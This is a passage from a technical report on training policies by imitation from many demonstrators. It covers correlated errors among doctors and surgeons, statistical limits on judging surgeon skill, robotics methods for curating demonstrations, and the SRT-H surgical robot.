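| 25 | under 0.01% | 8.5% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 10% |

The panel with hard cases gets worse as it grows beyond seven voters, because most voters are wrong on those cases and a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong answer. A low-temperature copy trained on many recordings corresponds to the last row.

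### Panels against their best member

Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, used 16,813 readings by 101 radiologists of 182 mammograms from women whose cancer status was known. The researchers drew random groups of up to 15 radiologists and combined their independent decisions on whether to recall each woman for more tests. On average, the groups found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than the best radiologist in the same group. Most of the gain came from the first nine members.

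On average, a single radiologist recalled 76.2% of the women with cancer and 33.6% of those without. By adjusting how many votes a recall required, a group of five could find 86.1% of cancers with about the same rate of false alarms, or cut false alarms to 22.6% while finding about as many cancers. If five radiologists with these rates had erred independently, a simple majority would have made both gains at once, finding 91% of cancers and recalling only 21% of healthy women. The real groups fell well short of that, so the radiologists' errors must have overlapped, but not so much that voting didn't help.

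An average over random groups can hide groups in which one member is far better than the rest. A 2016 study led by Ralf Kurvers examined this with more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by more than 140 doctors. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses*, groups outperformed their best member only when the members were similarly accurate. Otherwise, the best member did better alone. This was true for groups of different sizes, whether they took a majority vote or adopted the most confident doctor's diagnosis.

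The pattern also appeared in readings of lower-spine X-rays. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues, 2018) used the judgments of 13 chiropractors and radiologists who had each examined the same 300 images, 50 of which showed a serious abnormality. Each rater's score combined the share of abnormal images they caught with the share of normal images they cleared. At every group size tested, the majority judgment scored higher than the group members' average in all 250 groups drawn. The researchers also identified the best of three raters on 70% of the images, then compared that rater with the majority on the remaining 30%. A hospital would likewise have to choose its best rater from past cases and rely on them for future ones. The majority won only when the three raters were similarly accurate.

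These results don't transfer directly to a policy trained on a pool of demonstrators. A panel does worse than a standout member partly because each random slip by a weak member takes a full vote away from the right answer. A policy trained on plenty of recordings avoids this problem. Unequal skill hurts such a policy mainly when the weaker demonstrators make the same mistake, as they do with the rare variant.

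Pooling doctors' open-ended diagnoses reduces error but does not eliminate it. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used data from Human Dx, an online platform where doctors diagnose written cases. It found that groups of non-specialists outperformed individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own field. Across more than 1,500 cases, individuals were right 62.5% of the time, pairs 75.1% and groups of nine 85.6% (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *The doctors will see you now*).

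*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses for 2,133 cases. The correct diagnosis was missing from 49% of single physicians' lists and 22% of the combined lists of five physicians. If physicians missed diagnoses independently, all five would miss the correct one in only 2.8% of cases. Part of the gap between 22% and 2.8% arises because the combined list has just five places and can drop a diagnosis that only one physician named. The rest suggests that some cases are hard for nearly everyone. Neither study can show whether groups beat their best member, because many of the platform's users diagnosed only a few cases.

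### A separate model of each doctor

Training a network on doctors' judgments is closer to imitation learning than holding a vote is. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) first tested how random label errors affect a network's accuracy. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits after replacing half of the labels with random wrong ones, and its error rate rose only from 1.01% to 2.29%. With 80% of the labels wrong, the error rate was 8.23%. Even then, the right digit was the most common label, with 20% of the labels compared with about 9% for each wrong digit. If every wrong label had been the next digit up, the most common label for every digit would have been wrong, and the network would have learned the mistake.

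Random errors still made the labels much less informative. The researchers estimated that 60,000 labels with an 80% error rate contained about as much information as 1,000 correct ones.

They then turned to photographs of the retina, which doctors grade from 1 to 5 for damage caused by diabetes. The training set had 126,522 images. Fifty-four ophthalmologists and senior trainees had graded the training and validation images, each seeing only some of them. The usual method trains a network to predict the doctors' average opinion. Guan and colleagues instead gave the network a separate output for each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 images, and one shared output for the rest. They tested the networks on 3,547 other images, for which three retina specialists had discussed every disagreement until they agreed.

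| Method | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Predict the average opinion | 23.83% |
| Estimate the true grades first, allowing for each doctor's reliability | 23.74% |
| Predict each doctor separately, then average | 21.86% |
| Predict each doctor separately, then take a weighted average | 20.58% |
| The same, with weights that depend on the image | 20.63% |

Modeling each doctor separately reduced errors by about two percentage points, and weighting the doctors removed another 1.3 points. Letting the weights vary from image to image did not help, which Guan and colleagues attribute to the doctors' abilities being too similar. The study compares networks only with one another, so it doesn't show that any of them beat the best doctor.

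The weights would not correct a shared error either. The researchers set them so that, for each image, the models of doctors who had not graded it predicted the grades of those who had. A doctor's model therefore gained weight by predicting other doctors' opinions, so the weights mislead wherever most doctors are wrong. *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2019) also infers skill from agreement, so its method has the same limit.

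### Where shared errors come from

People can fail together without having learned anything from each other. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, recall a software experiment from 1986 in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Difficult inputs can explain this. In the earlier example of hard and easy cases, two voters with an error rate of 15% would both be wrong on 2.25% of cases if their errors were independent. The actual figure is

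0.1 × 0.6² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 4.5%

This is twice as high, although the voters have never met. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 150 primary care cases. In eight cases, all five AI systems got the leading diagnosis wrong, and every physician who answered also got it wrong in seven of those eight.

A common technique can also lead many surgeons into the same mistake. To remove a gallbladder, the surgeon cuts the cystic duct, which connects it to the main bile duct. Cutting the main duct instead is a serious injury. *Triangle of Safety Technique* describes the infundibular approach, which starts at the neck of the gallbladder, as the most common way to do the laparoscopic operation. *Twenty years after Erich Muhe* explains that this approach can create an optical illusion that hides the cystic duct and makes the main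 duct look like it. Some patients also have an unusual duct from the right side of the liver that surgeons mistake for the cystic duct, a real counterpart to the rare variant.

According to *When Critical View of Safety Fails*, Way and colleagues examined 252 bile duct injuries and attributed 97% of them primarily to a visual illusion. *Iatrogenic Bile Duct Injury* adds that surgeons failed to correct themselves even when they noticed irregularities, and puts the injury rate at about 0.5%.

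That rate is below the 2% threshold, but it doesn't show what a copy would do. If the illusion occurs in 0.5% of patients and deceives every surgeon, a low-temperature copy would injure every patient in whom it occurs. The injury rate among surgeons would be the same if the illusion occurred in 5% of patients and deceived one surgeon in ten, but the copy would then follow the other nine and injure nobody. We can't tell from Way and colleagues' cases which is true, because all of them ended in injury. An engineer would also need to know how many surgeons saw the same misleading anatomy and cut the correct duct.

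Outdated standards are harder to detect, because a whole profession may follow them without any visible mistake. Doctors gave steroids to patients with head injuries for more than 40 years, according to *Therapy of traumatic brain injury by modern agents and traditional Chinese medicine*, expecting the drugs to reduce brain swelling. The CRASH trial then assigned 10,008 adults at random to a steroid or a placebo. *Clinical Management in Traumatic Brain Injury* reports that 21.1% of the steroid group died within two weeks, compared with 17.9% of the placebo group. After six months, there were 173 more deaths in the steroid group, according to *Recent advances in traumatic brain injury*. The practice was common but not universal, and the doctors at the 239 participating hospitals were presumably unsure whether steroids helped, since they agreed to assign the treatment at random.

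An individual doctor could hardly have noticed the harm. A doctor who treated 100 patients with steroids and 100 without would expect about 21 deaths in the first group and 18 in the second, and about a quarter of the time would see more deaths in the second. A system that imitated doctors who gave steroids would have given them too, and recordings from more such doctors would only have made it do so more consistently.

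Shared training spreads mistakes as well as skills. For example, surgeons who learned from the same teacher may have the same bad habit. Language models may be an extreme case because they learn from much of the same text. Zöller and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong diagnosis more often than a model and a physician who were both wrong.

A mistake that comes from one hospital's protocol is easier to outvote if the pool includes surgeons from elsewhere. By the formula for correlated voters, nine surgeons whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.6 independent ones, while three with a correlation of 0.05 are worth 2.7. An engineer might therefore gain more from a few surgeons trained in different places than from many at one hospital.

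### How to tell them apart

The simplest test is to show the same person the same case twice. Guan and colleagues report that doctors who graded a retinal image again disagreed with their own earlier grade 29.3% of the time, while two different doctors disagreed 44.6% of the time. So a single doctor's inconsistency produces about two-thirds as much disagreement as there is between doctors, and a vote can remove much of the effect of that inconsistency. This test misses errors that every doctor makes every time, because they produce no disagreement.

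To find shared errors, someone has to establish the right answers. Amoei and colleagues propose an audit for a clinician and a language model that would also work for two demonstrators. Both judge the same cases separately, and the auditor counts how often they are wrong together. In their worked example of 1,000 cases, the clinician alone is wrong in 8.0%, the model alone in 6.0% and both in 1.5%. The clinician's total error rate is 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%, so independent errors would coincide in

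0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71%

of cases. The observed 1.5% is 2.1 times as high. For demonstrators, the auditor should also record whether they chose the same wrong action, because a low-temperature copy can survive mistakes that scatter.

Such audits need a lot of data. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a pair that fails together more than 1.2 times as often as expected by chance, and requiring the whole confidence interval to lie below that limit. At their example's error rates, a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. A rare anatomical variant may also barely affect the overall figure, so the auditor has to examine unusual anatomy separately. If 1% of patients have the variant, 1,000 operations will include only about ten examples.

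Two surgeons can't perform the same operation on the same patient, but an engineer could pause recordings just before a decisive step and ask several surgeons what they would do next. This would test their judgment but not their manual skill. The surgeons should answer before they confer, because seeing one answer can influence the next. Amoei and colleagues cite 58 cases from a randomized trial in which a language model listed all of a clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered after the clinician, and 3% of the time when it answered first.

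The trained policy can help the engineer decide which situations to check. In patients with the rare variant, it splits its probability 46% to 54%, a sign that the demonstrators disagree. Experts could review such situations before anyone lowers the temperature. Reviewing even a small part of the data can be worthwhile. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), a network for grading retinal images improved significantly after specialists settled disagreements over 0.22% of the training grades and the researchers used the settled grades for tuning.

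A policy trained on doctors who all gave steroids would have shown no such division. Experts reviewing its choices would probably have approved them, because they shared the doctors' belief. Pooling opinions could not have exposed the error; that took a comparison of deaths among about 10,000 patients.

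## Whether a good demonstrator can be recognised

Engineers will have fewer results for any one surgeon than the CRASH trial had for steroids. But to give skilled demonstrators more weight, they need a measure of skill, unless an algorithm estimates skill together with the policy. A poor measure would give more weight to less skilled demonstrators.

### Judging surgeons by their results

England's National Health Service first published death rates for individual surgeons in 2013. In *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016) calculated how often such figures would identify a surgeon whose patients die too often. Statisticians call this power, the chance that a test detects a real difference.

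In colon cancer surgery, 3% of patients died within 90 days, and the median surgeon had 55 operations on record over three years. A surgeon stands out only if his or her death rate exceeds a limit that allows for bad luck. For 55 operations, this limit is 11.4% by the method Harrison and colleagues used, so it takes seven deaths to exceed it. A surgeon with a true death rate of 9%, three times the norm, can expect only five. About four in five such surgeons would look acceptable, because the chance of seven or more deaths is just 22%, which agrees with the paper's figure of about 20%.

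Lowering the limit to five deaths would raise the chance of detecting a surgeon with triple the normal death rate to 56%, but 2.4% of ordinary surgeons would also exceed the limit by chance. If 37 of the 742 colon surgeons in the data had triple the normal rate, the lower limit would flag about 21 of them and wrongly flag 17 others.

More operations also raise the power, which passes 90% at just over 200, but a surgeon with the median caseload would need 11 years to do that many. Detection is harder for safer operations. About 0.07% of bariatric patients died in hospital, and Harrison and colleagues doubt that a surgeon could do enough of these operations in a whole career to give a good chance of detecting a death rate five times the norm. Only one of some 3,300 surgeons across six kinds of surgery was rated unacceptable on the published figures, but with so little power, this is weak evidence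 that the rest were good.

Walker, Neuburger and colleagues had warned of this "false complacency" when the figures first came out. LSHTM's *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons* gives their advice to use fairly common outcomes, and to report results by team or hospital where surgeons operate too rarely. They also suggested combining three to five years of data, according to Healio (2013), but a surgeon's skill may change in that time. Reporting by team is sensible for patients, but an engineer can't learn from it which member of the team to imitate.

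Complications are more frequent than deaths, so they need fewer operations. To distinguish a surgeon with complication rate p₁ from one with rate p₂, with 80% power and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each must have done about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

operations. With the rates of the lowest- and highest-rated surgeons in Michigan, 14.5% and 5.2%, n is about 160, or a year and a half's work for a low-rated surgeon there. With the Illinois rates of 20.6% and 15.5% it is about 890. With the severe complication rates estimated earlier from the Dutch registry, 3.8% and 2.3%, it is about 2,060, which would take even a busy Michigan surgeon more than eight years. And these are comparisons between the extremes. Most pairs of surgeons are closer together.

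### Shrinkage

An engineer who has only a few dozen operations per surgeon can still use them, but shouldn't take the raw rates at face value. Shrinkage pulls each surgeon's rate towards the average, and pulls hardest where there are fewest cases:

estimate = B × own rate + (1 − B) × average rate

B = V / (V + p(1 − p)/n)

V is the variance of surgeons' true complication rates, p is the average rate and n is the surgeon's number of operations. Suppose p is 18% and the true rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A surgeon with complications in 30% of 55 operations has a B of 0.13 and an estimated rate of 19.6%. If the 30% came from 500 operations, B would be 0.58 and the estimate 24.9%.

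B is also the share of the variation in measured rates that reflects real differences. In practice it can be very low. *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance*, a review, cites a study of 2,724 physicians in Illinois in which the median B across seven outcomes was 0.1, so for the typical outcome nine-tenths of the variation in the physicians' measured rates was noise.

Estimates shrunk towards the average predict future performance better than unshrunken ones, according to *Development and validation of risk-adjusted quality indicators for the long-term outcome*, a study of German hospitals. But shrinkage can also erase every difference between hospitals. *A Combined Measure of Procedural Volume and Outcome to Assess Hospital Quality* reports that this happens with Dutch bowel cancer surgery, where the numbers are small and every hospital is rated average. *Differential Safety Between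 Top-Ranked Cancer Hospitals and Their Affiliates* warns that shrinkage generally makes hospitals that seldom operate look better. If they really are worse than average, shrinking their estimates towards the average hides it. One could instead shrink each surgeon's estimate towards the average of those who operate equally often.

Suppose an engineer weights each surgeon's demonstrations by that surgeon's results, shrunk toward the average. With only a few dozen operations per surgeon, the shrunken results will be nearly the same, so the weights will be nearly equal and the training data will be close to the unweighted pool.

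### Ratings by peers, by oneself and by strangers

Ratings of recorded operations give an answer much sooner, and in several studies they were somewhat related to complications. In Michigan and Illinois, at least ten peers scored each video. Averaging ten scores removes most of the effect of disagreement between raters, but not the variation from one of a surgeon's operations to the next.

Suppose surgeons' true skill has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the quality of one surgeon's operations varies around that skill by 0.3, and raters' scores for the same video vary by 0.5. With one rater and one video, true skill accounts for 42% of the variation in scores. Ten raters of that video raise this to 68%, and an unlimited number to only 74%. Four raters on each of three videos raise it to 83%. On these assumptions, an engineer who can pay for a dozen ratings should spread them over several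 operations.

Letting surgeons choose their own videos can also hide inconsistency, which a study of reliability needs to measure. If a surgeon submits the best of five operations, its score will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the surgeon's usual level. That adds 0.23 points for a steady surgeon whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and 0.70 for an erratic one with a standard deviation of 0.6. The Michigan surgeons were asked for a representative operation, and perhaps most complied.

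Surgeons are poor judges of their own work. Varban, Thumma and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Impact of Surgeon Self-Awareness by Comparing Self vs Peer Ratings*, had 25 surgeons submit a video of a typical sleeve gastrectomy, which both they and their peers rated. The six surgeons with the highest ratios of self-rating to peer rating scored 2.98 with peers, and the six with the lowest scored 3.79. Those ratios imply that the first six gave themselves about 4.7 on average and the others about 3.6, the reverse of the peers' ranking. Some of this follows from the method, since dividing by the peer score puts people with low peer scores into the overrating group even if self-ratings are pure noise. But if self-ratings are pure noise, letting demonstrators grade their own recordings would not identify the good ones.

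The two groups had similar complication rates after sleeve operations. After gastric bypass, which is harder, leaks occurred in 0.65% of the overraters' patients and 0.27% of the others'.

Lay crowds can rate surgical skill faster and more cheaply than surgeons can, but the evidence on whether they agree with experts is mixed. *Spatial-temporal attention for video-based assessment of intraoperative surgical skill* (Wan, Peven and colleagues, 2024) reports that early studies found close agreement between crowd and expert ratings, while a later one found a poor correlation. A layperson can probably tell whether a surgeon's hands are steady, but less easily whether the surgeon is cutting the right duct.

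### Automatic scoring of video

Wan and colleagues trained neural networks to do the rating. They used 99 videos of one step of cataract surgery, in which the surgeon opens the membrane around the lens. An experienced surgeon had scored each video, and the researchers labelled 51 as expert and 48 as novice.

They measured performance by the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen expert video above a randomly chosen novice one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best two networks scored 0.88 on videos they had not trained on from the same collection. On 51 videos recorded at the same hospital a few years later, scores fell to between 0.22 and 0.67, depending on the network's design, and several networks did worse than guessing. The two that had scored 0.88 fell to 0.60 and 0.50.

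The new videos were harder because all the operators were trainees and the videos were more than twice as long on average. Only five of the 51 counted as expert, so the figures are imprecise. Training the networks to focus on the tips of the instruments usually helped. But performance dropped even though the hospital was the same. Another hospital would add different cameras, instruments and habits, so there is little reason to expect a smaller drop there.

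Larger models trained on more videos should do better than these, but the labels are harder to improve. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted phase recognition and skill assessment in laparoscopic surgery*, point out that expert annotations of skill can vary between raters, and that the JIGSAWS recordings cover only basic training tasks. A network trained on one surgeon's scores learns that surgeon's opinion of good technique, which may not lead to better outcomes for patients.

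### How robotics researchers score recordings

In robot learning, researchers usually score individual recordings instead of the people who made them, which allows for experts sometimes performing badly. They then train only on the best recordings, a practice they call curation.

The simplest scores describe motion. A jerky movement contains more rapid oscillations than a smooth one, so the frequencies in the hand's speed indicate how smooth the movement is. Other scores use the length of the recording or how much the movements vary.

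Outlier detection looks for recordings unlike the rest. An isolation forest, for example, repeatedly splits the recordings at random values of random features, such as average speed, and treats a recording as unusual if it is separated from the rest after only a few splits. A nearest-neighbour score measures how far each recording is from the ones most similar to it.

Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, score recordings by how well the situation predicts the action. Mutual information measures this in bits:

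I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H(A) is the uncertainty about the action before one knows the situation, and H(A | S) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose the needle is left of its target half the time and right of it the other half. A surgeon who always moves towards the target has an H(A) of 1 bit and an H(A | S) of 0, so the difference is 1 bit. For a surgeon who moves towards the target 80% of the time, the difference is 0.28 bits. A surgeon who always moves left is perfectly predictable, but the difference is 0 because H(A) is also 0.

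The DemInf method compresses situations and movements into short lists of numbers and estimates each moment's contribution from its nearest neighbours. It then averages these estimates over the recording. Scoring moments individually would be a mistake, because the moment a gripper closes is hard to predict but essential to the task.

On the robomimic can task, training on only the recordings that DemInf kept raised success by over 10% compared with training on all of them. On a real task of putting a pen in a cup, training on all the recordings did slightly better. DemInf scores pauses too highly, because a robot that stands still is very predictable. It must also overrate consistent mistakes, so it would not lower the score of a surgeon who always cuts the wrong duct when the anatomy is misleading.

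### Influence functions

A more direct approach is to ask what each recording does to the trained policy. One could remove a recording, retrain and test, but with 300 recordings that would take 300 rounds of training. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained network. For a recording ξ, the estimated effect of counting it slightly more is

−∇J(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(ξ)

The term ∇ℓ(ξ) describes how training on the recording ξ shifts the network's parameters θ. H describes how strongly the other data limit that shift, and ∇J describes how performance J changes as θ changes.

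In the earlier blood vessel example, a policy trained on squared error steers 1.2 mm left, the mean of seven surgeons at 3 mm left and three at 3 mm right. If left is positive, removing a recording at position x shifts the policy by an estimated (1.2 − x)/10 mm. Removing the recording of a surgeon who went right should therefore move the policy 0.42 mm to the left, and removing one of a surgeon who went left should move it 0.18 mm to the right. Retraining gives similar shifts of 0.47 mm and 0.20 mm.

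The policy is safe only beyond 2 mm, so the method recommends dropping the surgeons who went right, although there was nothing wrong with their work. Influence measures how a recording affects one particular policy, given the other recordings, not how skilled the person who made it is.

*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) measures J by having the robot try the task, 25 times for a real robot and 100 in simulation. It works out which recordings made the robot's actions more likely, then raises those recordings' scores when the robot succeeded and lowers them when it failed. This method therefore also learns from results, but uses them only to choose the demonstrations.

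In one of their tests, a robot had to put a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin, and the rest picked it up and put it down. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin so that sliding no longer worked. A policy trained on all the demonstrations always slid the bin and failed. After the demonstrations were curated with CUPID, the policy succeeded 84% to 88% of the time. Curating with DemInf did not fix the problem, because the pick-up demonstrations varied more and so scored lower. In another test, a robot taking books from a shelf had learned to choose its movement by the background colour. CUPID raised its success rate from 44% to 84%.

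Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, avoid test runs by measuring how training data influences a policy's predictions on a few recordings known to be good. Given 100 successful and 100 failed attempts at moving a can, with ten successes as the standard, their method chose a set in which 99.4% of the moments came from successes. A policy trained on this set succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best competing method. For grasping a real banana, the rates were 86.7% and 56.7%. Someone has to vouch for the ten recordings, which is far easier than grading hundreds, but if those ten share a bad habit, the method will favour data that shows the same habit.

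*Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (2026) describes a newer method that needs no test runs or retraining. It compares a pretrained policy's errors on each candidate recording with its errors on the task of interest. A candidate counts as useful if the policy represents the situations as similar and errs in the same direction on both. On three benchmarks, this approach matched the success rates of methods that measure performance, while using far fewer resources.

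### Two audits

Nearly all these results come from the people who invented the methods. In June 2026, Aarav Bedi at Berkeley published two audits that planted known faults in demonstrations and compared existing scores. One of them, *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, used a simple simulated robot that picks up an object and carries it to a goal. In each test, 40% of the demonstrations were faulty.

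One set had slight faults: shaky movements, tremor, recordings cut short, and detours. In the other, the robot opened its gripper while carrying the object and dropped it. The table shows how well each score separated good recordings from faulty ones, on the same 0 to 1 scale as for the surgical videos, where 0.5 is guessing. The last column gives the success rate of a policy trained on the recordings the score kept from the gripper-fault set.

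| Score | Slight faults detected | Early release detected | Policy success after early release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.87 | 0.86 | 48.0% |
| Agreement with the average path | 0.53 | 0.76 | 37.3% |
| Isolation forest | 0.97 | 0.54 | 35.3% |
| Length | 0.63 | 0.50 | 38.7% |
| Variety of movement | 0.00 | 0.47 | 30.7% |
| Combined score | 0.00 | 0.29 | 32.0% |
| Smoothness | 0.48 | 0.24 | 27.3% |
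| No filtering | | | 36.0% |
| Perfect filtering | | | 62.7% |

The isolation forest detected the slight faults almost perfectly, but its performance was close to chance on the serious one, releasing the load early. It uses only summaries of the movements, and a robot that drops its load moves much as usual. Only the two scores that follow the arm's path detected the early release. The smoothness score ranked the faulty recordings above the sound ones. The score for variety of movement did the same for the slight faults, because tremor adds variety.

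Slight faults did less harm. The policy succeeded 55.3% of the time without filtering and 71.3% with the isolation forest, close to the 72.0% from perfect filtering. But filtering by smoothness, which had detected nothing, gave 70.0%, so these figures are weak evidence. Each method also had only three training runs, and some results varied by 20 points. The early release is a small example of a shared error, which averaging doesn't remove.

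Better detection also didn't ensure a better policy. Nearest neighbours and agreement with the average path both detected the early release, with scores of 0.86 and 0.76, but nearest neighbours recovered over a third of the lost performance, while agreement with the average path recovered almost none.

The other audit, *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (Bedi, 2026), used a more realistic simulator in which an arm moves a bowl to a plate. In 64 of the 80 demonstrations, the arm dropped the bowl. A policy trained on all 80 succeeded 3.3% of the time, while one trained on only the other 16 succeeded 93.3% of the time. For each score, Bedi kept the 60 demonstrations ranked highest.

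| Score | Early release detected | Policy success |
|---|---|---|
| Time at which the gripper opens | 0.80 | 13.3% |
| Smoothness and gripper time combined | 0.76 | 91.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.71 | 58.9% |
| Agreement with the average path | 0.64 | 90.0% |
| Smoothness | 0.45 | 63.3% |
| Isolation forest | 0.44 | 3.3% |
| Steadiness of movement | 0.28 | 77.8% |

The best detector gave nearly the worst policy, and the worst detector gave a fairly good one. Detection would be worthless as a guide if these results were reliable, but there is reason to doubt them. A set of 60 recordings can include at most 16 sound ones, so the bowl was dropped in at least 44 of them (73%), whichever score was used to choose them. It is hard to see how a policy trained on such a set could succeed 90% of the time when one trained on a set with 80% faulty recordings almost never did. Three of the scores also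 used sound demonstrations as their reference, which an engineer may not have. The first audit supports the same point with less dramatic results and is easier to believe.

The second audit does show that a score can seem to detect faulty recordings when it is only measuring their length. The faulty recordings ran for 500 steps and the sound ones for about 325. Before Bedi cut them all to the same length, five of the scores separated the two kinds perfectly by length alone.

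*Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (2026) compares strategies on three tasks, including one that scores each phase of a task with whatever measure suits it. That strategy was never the best and was the worst on two tasks, because the phases without faults added noise to the one phase that mattered.

### A score that takes ten seconds

A month before the audits, *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, 2026) proposed a measure that needs no training. It breaks the path of the robot's hand into frequencies, adds up the power in all of them and discards the recordings with the highest total. The idea is that beginners wobble and correct themselves, which adds high frequencies.

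They kept half the data in eight simulated tests, four of which used recordings from 15 non-experts. The average success rate was 58% without filtering, 74% with their measure, 71% with DemInf and 53% with CUPID. Their measure took ten seconds per dataset, while the other two took five or six hours. They also asked five older adults, most of them in their eighties, to teach a real robot to open a microwave. Filtering with their measure raised the average success rate from 15% to 38%, though DemInf did much better for one of the five.

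The measure seems to work, but probably not for the reason given. By Parseval's theorem, the total power over all frequencies equals the sum of the squared positions multiplied by the number of recorded moments. The order of the positions therefore does not affect the score, and shuffling a smooth path into a zigzag would leave it unchanged. Duration does affect it, since a recording twice as long, with the hand in the same places, scores four times as high. Sojib and colleagues compared their measure with path length and jerkiness but not with duration. Weak operators do take longer in the robomimic data, so duration is a fair guide to skill there. Length detected nothing in Bedi's first audit, where dropping the object did not change the length of the recording.

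CUPID's poor result seems to contradict its own paper. This may be partly because of the fixed rule of discarding half the demonstrations. Agia and colleagues had already found that removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse on the robomimic nut task, while about 15% of the data was enough for lifting a cube. Even when Sojib and colleagues kept the half of the nut-task demonstrations that human graders rated highest, the success rate went from 87% to 85% in one version and from 87% to 90% in another.

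### Skilled, unusual and useful

In both surgery and robotics, a demonstrator who looks skilled may not get better results. In the Michigan sleeve study, surgeons whose technique impressed their peers had no fewer complications overall, and a robot can move smoothly and still drop its load. The demonstrations that picked up the recycling bin were a minority and looked untidy, but only they worked when the weight shifted. An outlier detector could not tell them from clumsy ones. Measuring results comes closest to what an engineer wants, but even that can be misleading, since the best surgeon may get the hardest patients.

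The choice of measure should depend on which kind of failure the engineer is worried about. Motion scores are easy to obtain and suit a pool of beginners who fumble, but they are nearly useless for detecting wrong decisions made confidently. To detect those, an engineer needs outcomes, or an expert who looks at what the demonstrator did at the decisive moment rather than how gracefully they did it.

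A robot is also easier to test than a surgeon because its engineer can run it hundreds of times on artificial tissue to see whether a change in the data helped. By the formula given above, telling a policy that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 60% of the time takes about 80 attempts with each, which can be done in an afternoon for some tasks. But failures as rare as serious surgical injuries are no easier for the engineer to measure than for the health service.

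### What strict filtering throws away

Suppose 10 out of 1,000 recorded operations involve an unusual arrangement of vessels. These operations tend to be slow and hesitant. If the recordings are scored by length and the longest half is discarded, including nine of these ten, the policy learns the rare variant from a single example. Its performance on ordinary patients may well improve, and a test on ordinary patients would show only that improvement.

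Recoveries are at risk for the same reason. Someone who drops a needle and retrieves it takes longer and moves less directly than someone who never drops it. Sojib and colleagues leave task success out of their measure because they recognise that recoveries by non-experts are valuable. But a measure that grows with duration will rate most recoveries as poor. Lee and colleagues had a related problem when they selected single moments instead of whole recordings, because they got a great many grasps and too little of the reaching that comes before. They also warn that keeping too few recordings reduces the range of situations covered, and advise trying several sizes for the selected set.

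Ranking recordings one at a time makes this worse. If the twenty best all show the same easy approach, a strict filter keeps twenty examples of that approach. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *TUCO*. Like CUPID, their method estimates which of the robot's test runs each demonstration made more likely. It then builds the training set step by step, preferring demonstrations that support success in ways the set doesn't yet cover. When the method selected from a pool of simulated demonstrations, success rates on three real tasks were 35 to 80 percentage points higher than with the whole pool.

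Even this method can only protect recordings of situations that appear in the test runs. If no test run includes the unusual vessels, the method gives no credit to the recordings of those ten patients, and the engineer has to set them aside by hand before filtering begins.

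## What surgical robots trained on demonstrations have shown

Researchers could test this report's question directly in surgery by recording several surgeons doing the same operation, counting how often each one failed, training a policy on all their recordings, and counting its failures on similar cases. None of the robots described here has been tested this way, though one has been compared with an expert surgeon.

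### Clipping and cutting on pig organs

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Johns Hopkins and Stanford that controls a da Vinci robot during part of a gallbladder removal. In this phase, the surgeon clips the cystic duct and the neighbouring artery shut, then cuts both. The robot worked on pig organs outside the body.

SRT-H consists of two networks, both trained by imitation. Every three seconds, the high-level network takes the five most recent camera images and produces an instruction for the next step, such as grabbing the gallbladder. It also produces a corrective instruction, such as moving the left gripper closer, and a flag for whether a correction is needed. The low-level network receives the corrective instruction if the flag is set and the next-step instruction otherwise, and turns it into about two seconds of movement.

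The operators recorded ordinary demonstrations and corrective ones, in which they deliberately put the robot in a bad position, such as a missed grasp, and then showed how to recover. A skilled operator can supply as many examples of recovery this way as a clumsy one. The project's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), shows the clip applier reaching for both tubes at once until the high-level network redirects it to one.

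*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a news account of the study, reports that the high-level network chose the right next step 97% of the time but the right correction only 70% of the time. A wrong correction often does little harm because the network can issue a new one three seconds later, but that would not help after a cut in the wrong place.

It's less clear who the robot copied. The Robot Report describes the demonstrators as university surgeons, but the project page mentions only a "data collector" and doesn't give the number of operators or their experience. Hansen, Kim and colleagues have since published the recordings in *ImitateCholec* (2026).

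The robot was trained on about 18,000 demonstrations, but they came from only 34 organs and lasted about 17 hours in total. The procedure has 17 steps, so there were roughly 31 demonstrations of each step per organ, each three or four seconds long. The data therefore contained much repetition and little variety in anatomy. If 1% of organs had an unusual arrangement of vessels, there would be a 71% chance that none of the 34 had one.

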